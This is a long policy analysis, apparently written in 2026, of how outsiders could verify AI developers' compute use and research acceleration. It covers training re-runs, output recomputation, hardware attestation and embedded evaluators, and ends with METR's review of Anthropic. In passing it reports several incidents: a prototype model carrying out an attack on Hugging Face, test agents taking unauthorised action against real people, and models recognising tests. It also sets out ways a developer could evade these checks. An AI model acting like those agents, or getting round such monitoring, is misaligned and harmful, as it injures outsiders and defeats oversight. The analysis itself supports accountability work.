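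Network traffic can give a verifier limited evidence of how a developer uses its computing power, because text for customers leaves the data centre while the output of research agents mostly stays inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster of chips, for a verifier to examine later. If the models generated far more text than customers received, the developer would have to explain the difference. However, the developer could still send research output to a company it secretly controlled and call that company a customer.

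Rules based on the size of training runs are poorly suited to limiting AI-led research. MIRI's draft would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. A developer could conduct 1,000 experiments of 5 × 10²¹ operations each, or 5 × 10²⁴ in total, without seeking approval. The compute that its agents used to design the experiments wouldn't count towards the limit.

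Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and would prohibit research that advances general AI, as well as large training runs. They expect to verify this partly by tracking the people with the necessary skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. That plan was reasonable when research required people, but they also warn that once AI can do much of the work of developing AI, limits would have to cover running models as well as training them, which would require more intrusive checks. Judging by the figures that developers published in 2026, AI may be close to that point.

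### Re-running parts of a training run

A sensor can show that a chip was training, but not which model it trained or on what data. A verifier can check the developer's claims about a training run by repeating parts of the run. Shavit proposed roughly the following procedure.

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, the order of the data and its settings by registering a hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.
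2. During training, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. It stores a hash of the copy where the developer can't change it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the data, the settings and full copies of the model, called checkpoints, saved at regular intervals.
4. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips, collects the hashes and asks for the transcript that explains each one.
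5. On a small, isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, the verifier chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. It loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed and compares the result with the later one.
6. If they match closely enough, the verifier runs programs on the transcript to check whether the run obeyed the rules. It doesn't need to see the developer's data.

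Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing power as the original and still not produce exactly the same model. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. These differences grow as training continues. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that a few training steps from a fixed starting point, on fixed data, are reproducible apart from these rounding differences.

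The verifier therefore has to accept a near match, which a dishonest developer could exploit. Researchers have already fooled early versions of this check with fake transcripts. Shavit acknowledges that nobody has a version that is proven secure, and finding one is harder here because a government might spend more on a fake than the original run cost. He suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing how they will test it.

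As with false records, a verifier who repeats 300 randomly chosen segments has about a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% of them are false. If the run has 100,000 segments of equal length, this takes only 0.3% of the original compute. But if only ten segments are false, the chance of finding one falls to 3%. A developer couldn't hide a run ten times the declared size in ten segments, but might hide a small amount of forbidden training data.

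The 95% figure holds only if the developer committed to the log beforehand and the log covers every chip. If the forbidden work ran on chips missing from the log, all 300 segments would still match.

Reinforcement learning makes the commitment harder, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run. Shavit sees no obvious way to commit to data that doesn't exist yet. A developer could register each batch as soon as the model produced it, but the verifier would also need to check that the declared model had produced that batch.

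### Recomputing a model's output

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to check which model produced a given text. A language model gives every possible next token a score. To add variety, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, and anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. A verifier with the seed and a trusted copy of the model can recalculate the totals and measure

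gap = total for the verifier's top token − total for the token the developer reported

If the totals are 12.40 for "car" and 12.39 for "vehicle" and the developer reported "vehicle", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. A gap of 3 suggests a different model, different settings or altered text. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens because a single gap is weak evidence.

Checking that a rerun reproduces a model's output exactly wouldn't work, because the output can vary even without deliberate randomness. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers. With a shared random seed, however, more than 98% of tokens matched. Comparing tokens this way almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version with its numbers compressed to 4 bits, using only 300 tokens of output. A variant that also compares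 a compressed record of the model's internal activity needed only two tokens. Differences between chips still affect the results: when the honest examples came from both A100 and H200 chips, a slight change in the randomness setting was harder to detect for one of the models.

The check takes fairly little computing, because a model can often process a finished text three to five times as fast as it could write it. Zero-knowledge proofs would give stronger assurance, by letting a developer prove mathematically, without revealing the model, that it ran a computation. But producing one for 2,000 tokens from a fairly small model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

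Recomputation shows that the declared model could have produced the declared output, but ruling out other work on the chips in between requires combining it with other evidence. When Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the verifier could repeat the declared work under known conditions and that the developer faced other restrictions, the largest amount of hidden work consistent with the power readings fell from 116% of capacity to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 chips, 5.9% is still equivalent to 5,900 chips working full time.

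### Hardware attestation

With attestation, a chip provides signed evidence of the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, its hardware calculates a hash of the built-in software and signs it with the key. A verifier can check the signature remotely and confirm that the chip is running an approved version, such as one that saves the traces Shavit's plan requires. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Shavit reports that several large chip designers have agreed to include an open-source security component that could support attestation.

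The software to monitor AI work in this way doesn't exist yet, according to Kimpson and colleagues. Even if it did, the developer keeps the chips in its own building, and someone with unlimited physical access to a chip could eventually defeat its protections. To detect such tampering, Shavit proposes that inspectors check a random sample of chips for physical damage. Older chips may lack the necessary hardware, and their owners could decline to install the software. A state might also suspect that a chipmaker in a rival country had built in a secret way to switch the monitoring off.

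### Combining the methods in an agreement

Because every method has gaps, proposals for international agreements combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including devices that tap the network between chips, sensors outside the chips, and interviews and whistleblower programmes. The idea is that a state might defeat any one layer but would struggle to defeat them all.

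MIRI's draft depends more on inspectors and strict limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, only in monitored facilities, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Better attestation could later replace some of the inspections. A plan based on inspectors could start before the new devices exist, but states would have to accept far more intrusion. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and use roughly as much power as a small restaurant kitchen, so undeclared groups just above the limit would be very hard to find.

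Using several checks adds less protection than it seems to if the same trick defeats more than one of them. Suppose three checks each have a 70% chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But meters, network taps and re-run segments all apply only to declared sites. If the violation happens in an undeclared building, all three fail together, and adding a fourth check of the same kind wouldn't help. A good scheme therefore needs at least one strong method for finding undeclared chips as well as one for checking declared work.

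Most of this work concerns what is technically possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods for verifying and enforcing agreements but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may decide whether a state admits inspectors. In August 2026 IFP recommended that the US government and industry build shared test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Until someone builds such a data centre, nobody will know how well these methods work together against a determined opponent.

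| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Access needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip directory and inspections | Who holds each registered chip | Chips sold before it began, smuggled chips, and use | Factories, sales records and random chips | Proposed |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | Small sites, and what the chips do | None for images; utilities for power records | In use for large sites |
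| Cloud providers' records | How much compute each customer rented | Customers who split work or hide their identity | Providers' accounts | Billing records exist; audits proposed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and the purpose of work | Anything that nobody reports | Protected contact with staff | Staff already talk to the press; programmes for an agreement proposed |
| Power or current sensors | Whether chips are training or doing undeclared work | The purpose of the work, and much of its amount | A sensor at the site or on each chip | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
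| Network taps | What data enters and leaves a cluster | Work on untapped clusters | Devices on every connection | Proposed |
| Re-running training segments | That a logged run followed its declared steps | Unlogged runs, rare false segments and good fakes | Checkpoints, data and a trusted cluster | Tested in research; proposed for large runs |
| Recomputing output | That the declared model could have produced the text | Other work on the same chips | Model, input, output and seed | Tested on openly available models |
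| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip is running | Physical tampering, older chips and the purpose of the work | Secure chips and occasional inspections | Components exist; monitoring of AI work proposed |

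## Arranging access for independent reviewers

Most checks depend on the developer granting access, although satellites can photograph a data centre without permission. An outsider who wants to re-rate research tasks, plant test cases among agents' records or repeat part of a training run needs a contract with the company. The contract settles who the reviewer is and who pays it, what it may see and for how long, whom it may interview, what it may publish, and whom it may warn if it finds something dangerous. Poor terms on any of these points can stop the reviewer from finding or reporting a problem.

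### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Under the plan Amodei published in September 2026, embedded evaluators would verify a company's safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the AI-led share. They would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reports that Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

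Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has since become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the argument, but the fact that an unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack supports it.

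Negotiating the details was harder. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

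### What they have arranged since

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

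OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations, each with a defined project. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

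| Developer and reviewer | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Bottom tier | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, Faculty (part of the consultancy Accenture) | Test models and assess whether they behave as intended | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
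| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Look for subversion in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| OpenAI, METR | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and test the monitors | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Review the company's alignment tests | Six weeks on site | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
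| OpenAI, Goodfire (an interpretability company) | Monitor and debug training runs | Researchers inside the company | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, which supports his conclusion. An evaluator on these terms who noticed something odd in another model might not be able to ask about it, whereas an employee could. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

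Defined projects do have an advantage, because a team that has to answer four questions in four months will probably answer them, whereas a team with unrestricted access could spend that time learning where to find information. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that reviewers set out to verify or disprove specific safety claims. One claim at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Evaluators could disprove this with a single clear counterexample, but they could never read enough transcripts to prove it.

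### What each level of access can establish

| What the reviewer can use | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer's statements are clear and fit together | Whether they are true |
| The finished model | A minimum for what the model can do | How the developer built it, or how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Unreleased versions, with their reasoning and internal activity | How behaviour changed during training, and some signs that a model recognises tests | What agents did in their everyday work |
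| Internal documents, logs and data | Whether published figures match the records | Whether the records are complete |
| Systems and staff | Which records exist, who made the decisions, and whether anyone acts on alerts | Anything in the excluded areas, or that several people are determined to hide |

Using public documents, an outsider can check only the arithmetic and the definition behind Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of its research. Access to the finished model helps very little with checking the rest. Reviewers need internal data to rate the tasks again, and access to staff to find unrecorded work.

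Deeper access to models is also becoming more important because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a test result is worthless if the model behaves well only under test. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several recent models have written in their reasoning that they might be in a test. An evaluator who sees only the answers would miss this. Even seeing the reasoning may not help for long, since Apollo Research expects more capable models to be better at hiding what they have noticed.

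The exclusions from METR's access at Anthropic also limit what it can check. It is harder to tell whether a sudden improvement came from AI's help or from a better design that people thought of when the evaluator can't see the architecture. Without customer data, an evaluator can't use the conversations themselves to confirm that computing power labelled "serving customers" was used for that purpose.

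Even a reviewer with extensive access may have to trust that nobody has doctored what they see. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the reviewer. The pilots at OpenAI probably belong towards the bottom of this scale despite their deep access, because they end after weeks or months and depend heavily on records that OpenAI supplies. Reaching the top would require independent evidence, such as chip inspections and power meters might one day provide.

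### What the reviewer may publish

On 14 October METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment, in which it asks developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. As a compromise on redaction, the developer may remove non-public information, but METR may disclose the removal and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material.

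Suppose a review concludes that a monitor misses most sabotage, and the developer removes the test results behind that conclusion. Readers who didn't know about the removal would think METR had no evidence. If METR can tell them about it, they know the conclusion rests on evidence, although they can't weigh it. The right also means that readers learn something when METR doesn't mention a removal. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

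Agreements differ in how much a developer may redact. In METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. For the embedded team, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The second arrangement is much better for readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve the industry-wide report.

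A developer could still redact only the evidence for unfavourable conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo Research for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property often overlaps with what a reviewer needs to judge risk. A developer will therefore usually be able to cite intellectual property as a reason for a redaction. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for disputes. Such a procedure would protect readers best if someone outside the company could see the disputed passage and make the final decision.

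Reviewers also need to describe their own work. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, lists six things a report should cover: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, the resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. METR (2025) reports that its staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. If every review followed such a list, readers could quickly compare, for example, how much time each team had.

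### Whom the reviewer may talk to and warn

Staff know things that logs don't record, such as which alerts everyone ignores. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can suggest employees to speak to, but can speak only to those the company selects. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

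An engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can report this if the logs show the gap, but if no logs exist, it must rely on OpenAI to admit the lapse. The rule is reasonable in that one employee's offhand remark may be wrong, but it gives the company the most control when there is the least other evidence.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to reviewers. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A contract that names the topics staff may discuss, and protects them when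 they do, would remove some of the doubt about what they can safely say. Selecting interviewees at random from a full staff list would help more, because nobody could tell who had volunteered.

Warnings are more urgent than reports, so contracts need an exception for imminent harm that names in advance whom the reviewer may call, for instance a government agency and any organisation under threat. An evaluator who had understood OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have had 11 days to warn Hugging Face before the main attack, but a contract that made evaluators wait 30 days before telling anyone outside OpenAI would have prevented a timely warning. The exception can be narrow, because a warning need not reveal how the model works.

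### Does METR depend on the companies it reviews?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from the employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it assesses, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew this access, METR would have to pay for it or cut back its work.

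The fear of losing access to the companies may matter more. An evaluator without access has no reviews to publish, and the developer can choose somebody else next time. Wijk and colleagues admitted that concern about discouraging future invitations influenced some of their drafting.

One case suggests that METR can resist this pressure. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than anyone else. This is good evidence that one critical review didn't end the relationship, but it doesn't show whether METR softened any criticisms or how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a product launch.

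Accenture has closer commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays it directly for the evaluation and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer if they have other significant commercial business with it. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but the team doing the evaluation may still feel pressure if its bonuses depend on keeping the client happy.

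### Lessons from financial auditing

Companies have paid outsiders to check their accounts for well over a century, and some of those audits have failed badly. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed a year later because of debts it had hidden. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist, although its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly whether it held the money.

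The Enron scandal illustrates the risk of consulting ties like Accenture's. Wirecard shows that even a formally independent auditor can accept the client's copy of a record it should have obtained itself. An AI evaluator makes the same mistake if it accepts the developer's list of research tasks or chips without comparing it with other records.

After Enron, the US Congress created a board to inspect auditors, banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. AI evaluators could adopt the consulting ban immediately, but the inspection board and partner rotation need more thought.

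**Pooled funding and assignment.** Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and a regulator could assign the reviewers. The best evidence for this comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Half the factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked by other inspectors. False reports that a factory met the limit fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because the experiment made them all at once. Measuring pollution is also far easier than judging an AI company, but the incentive to please whoever pays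 is the same. A fund run by the developers would keep much of that incentive, so having an independent body assign reviewers is probably more important than pooling the money.

**Rotation.** A new reviewer has no friendship to protect and may notice what its predecessor had stopped seeing. But it has to learn how the company works, which could take most of a six-week project. There are also few organisations to choose from. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. Changing the individuals every year or two while keeping the same organisation would be a workable start.

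An auditor who can be sued for carelessness has reason to be careful. But a nonprofit with $71 million in commitments couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and the risk of a ruinous lawsuit might lead it to write vague reports or decline the work. It makes more sense to hold a developer liable for hiding records from its reviewer, because the developer can prevent the deception and afford the damages.

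Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for a government, and a bank can't remove them. METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, so the comparison is more accurate about where the evaluators work than about how much power they have.

### Can a weak review do harm?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and he fears the public will mistake a check of a small part for a check of the whole.

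The numbers partly support his view. Six people could read all of the about 50 cases a week that Anthropic's monitors pass to human reviewers. Reading the 100,000 transcripts a week that the monitors flag, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 people working full time. METR can have AI models do much of the reading, but the models proved unreliable at it in the Hugging Face investigation.

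A clean result should reassure people more if the review was likely to find any problem that existed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem. If a review that would find it nine times in ten reports nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the review would find it only two times in ten, the chance falls only to about 17%. A weak review does little harm to readers who know it was weak, but it does harm if a government relaxes its own checks, or a company gives its agents more freedom, as though the chance were 2%.

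This is a good argument for publishing the scope of every review, but it does little to justify keeping reviewers out until they can check everything. Even a small team can find a definite fault. In three weeks, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Such findings are useful no matter how much the team left unread.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape control. Cotra, who works at METR but is writing for herself, would rather have the evidence made public for many researchers to debate than rely on a trusted reviewer's verdict. Her objection is strong for claims that a model is safe, but weaker for claims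 about what share of agent activity a monitor examined or how many chips a company rents, which a reviewer can already check against records.

### Harm that reviewers can cause

When a developer shares secrets with an evaluator, attackers gain another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality so that fewer staff know the most sensitive things (METR, 2026).

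Having evaluators work on the developer's own computers keeps files from leaving the building, but evaluators can still carry ideas to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods. But a company that can see which files an evaluator opens may guess which test is coming, which would spoil a test with planted cases. Evaluators should be able to prepare such tests on equipment that the developer can't watch.

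Tests can also harm people not involved in them. Evaluators often run cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, and may connect the model to the open internet. During one routine test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's models also went beyond the limits of outside evaluations, including one with the company Irregular on 29 July. Epoch AI reported in November that agents in a third party's evaluation had probed its website. METR said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

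A government institute, a private company and a developer have all lost control of a test in much the same way. OpenAI responded by promising to review the conditions for stopping a test and how it handles outsiders' requests for internet access. A contract could go further by requiring a simulated internet unless the test needs the real one, a person on duty at all hours who can stop the agents, and prompt notice to anyone the agents may have affected. It should also state whether the developer or the evaluator pays for any damage, because otherwise each has a reason to leave the precautions to the other.

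## A full review in practice: METR at Anthropic in 2026

METR's review of Anthropic is probably the most thorough published outside check of a developer's pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, the point by which it plans to have much stronger safeguards in place. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company then invited METR to check the claim. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already reached that point in July, though readers can retrace only part of METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

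### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), or roughly half a year of one person's time in total. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

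METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted the detailed list of what it had supplied, but Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of it:

- **Models.** Benchmark and capability-index scores for internal models, sample tasks, and what agents spent on those tasks.
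- **Training.** The history of improvements in algorithms, in the use of chips and data, and in the strength of models at each stage of training, along with figures for training compute.
- **Staff.** Headcount, records of which people had contributed which advances, and surveys by team of how much AI helped.
- **Daily work.** Lines of code, proposed code changes, spending on agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own.
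- **Anthropic's own analysis.** Internal studies of the same questions, and forecasts for a future model.

METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff on a wide range of topics agreed in advance, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to supply information it considered too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

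Throughout the review, two Anthropic researchers met often with METR, collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more about measuring acceleration. Without them, METR would probably have needed far longer than eleven weeks to interpret the data. The drawback is that the people who knew Anthropic's own estimates best also helped to select and explain the evidence for checking them.

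NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It's hard to say which answer the company would have preferred. Investors may like to hear that progress has doubled, but the same finding brings Anthropic closer to burdensome obligations under its own rules and invites government attention.

### Estimating the speedup

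METR published two estimates that are easy to confuse. The narrower one is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The broader one is a judgement that also draws on non-public evidence. METR believed that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the people on the project held this view, but not all.

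The range of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. It also depends on one assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Suppose a new model solves five hard tasks that the previous one failed. How much it has improved depends on how much harder those tasks are than the ones the previous model could solve. METR got its range of 1.1 to 2.9 by varying this assumption, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

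METR's estimate of 1.4, which included other developers' models, falls outside the confidence interval for the same reason. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and the 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the 1.9 may be a fair measure of its progress. Testing old and new models from several companies on tasks none of them had seen would help show which explanation is right.

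Anthropic's own estimates rose during METR's review. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. The unreleased models that brought METR's estimate to 1.9 were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

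These three models are the main evidence that Claude Mythos was not just a single jump. After a single jump, the next few models should have fallen back towards a line parallel to the old one. They stayed well above that line, which makes a lasting change in pace more likely. But three models is a small sample, and they may share much of their design and training.

METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. This kind of check has to use the same type of date for every model. If a company's scores rise 29 points in 12 months, but an analyst dates the last model two months too early relative to the first, the pace appears to be 35 points a year. Only the developer's records show when an unreleased model came into internal use, so these dates are worth checking as carefully as the scores.

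### Why the figure could be too high or too low

METR gave three reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or to the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

The last of these could make a large difference. According to dprkay's post, the steeper line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, so an acceleration of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15. If a more normal pace for a company in Anthropic's position had been 20, the acceleration would be 1.45 with the same recent models.

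METR also gave three reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again very recently, and a line fitted to a whole year of data would mostly miss that. AI may take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. Growth on the index has also sometimes understated how much models improved in the real world.

METR also saw some of the data on real work at Anthropic that Naam lacked, including records of research that AI had done autonomously. But METR's firmest conclusion is still about well-specified tasks.

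### How METR decided that AI was the main cause

METR did not initially expect to find much acceleration. Improvements tend to get harder to find, and past progress depended on ever more computing power, so a company has to keep increasing its inputs even to maintain a steady pace. For the pace to double, some input to the research would have had to grow remarkably fast, so METR looked for that input. The result is a little more convincing because the team had not expected it.

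More computing power was the obvious explanation for the faster pace, but METR is confident that it ruled out faster growth in training compute. Training compute may still have grown at its usual rate. If a company triples its training compute every year, that tripling helped produce the old pace, so another year of tripling can't explain why the pace has doubled.

Experiments also need computing power, and Anthropic's total spending on research and training rose roughly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't show how much of that paid for extra experiments, or how many of those people would have run anyway if they had had the chips.

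Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. This agrees with METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's part grew afterwards. But one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

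Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they tried far more of their ideas once AI did the programming. This is a plausible explanation of AI's effect, and a verifier could test it by counting experiments per researcher before and after the change and checking how many of the extra ones improved a model. If hardly any did, the extra experiments would explain little of the progress.

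The Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji and reported 12-fold productivity, were much weaker evidence. METR said that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but evidence this vague would also have been consistent with a speedup of 1.5 or 3 times.

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is therefore a judgement, reached mainly by excluding other explanations and weighing what staff said. Such an argument fails if the analyst overlooks an explanation or dismisses one too quickly. METR had data that could have exposed such a mistake, such as records of who contributed which advances. Readers can't tell how well METR used that data, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate.

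METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This is the weakest of its main findings. METR said it was not confident in its current assessment. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and further information might have changed it again. The bottleneck analysis is also among the material that Mowshowitz lists as redacted.

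### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

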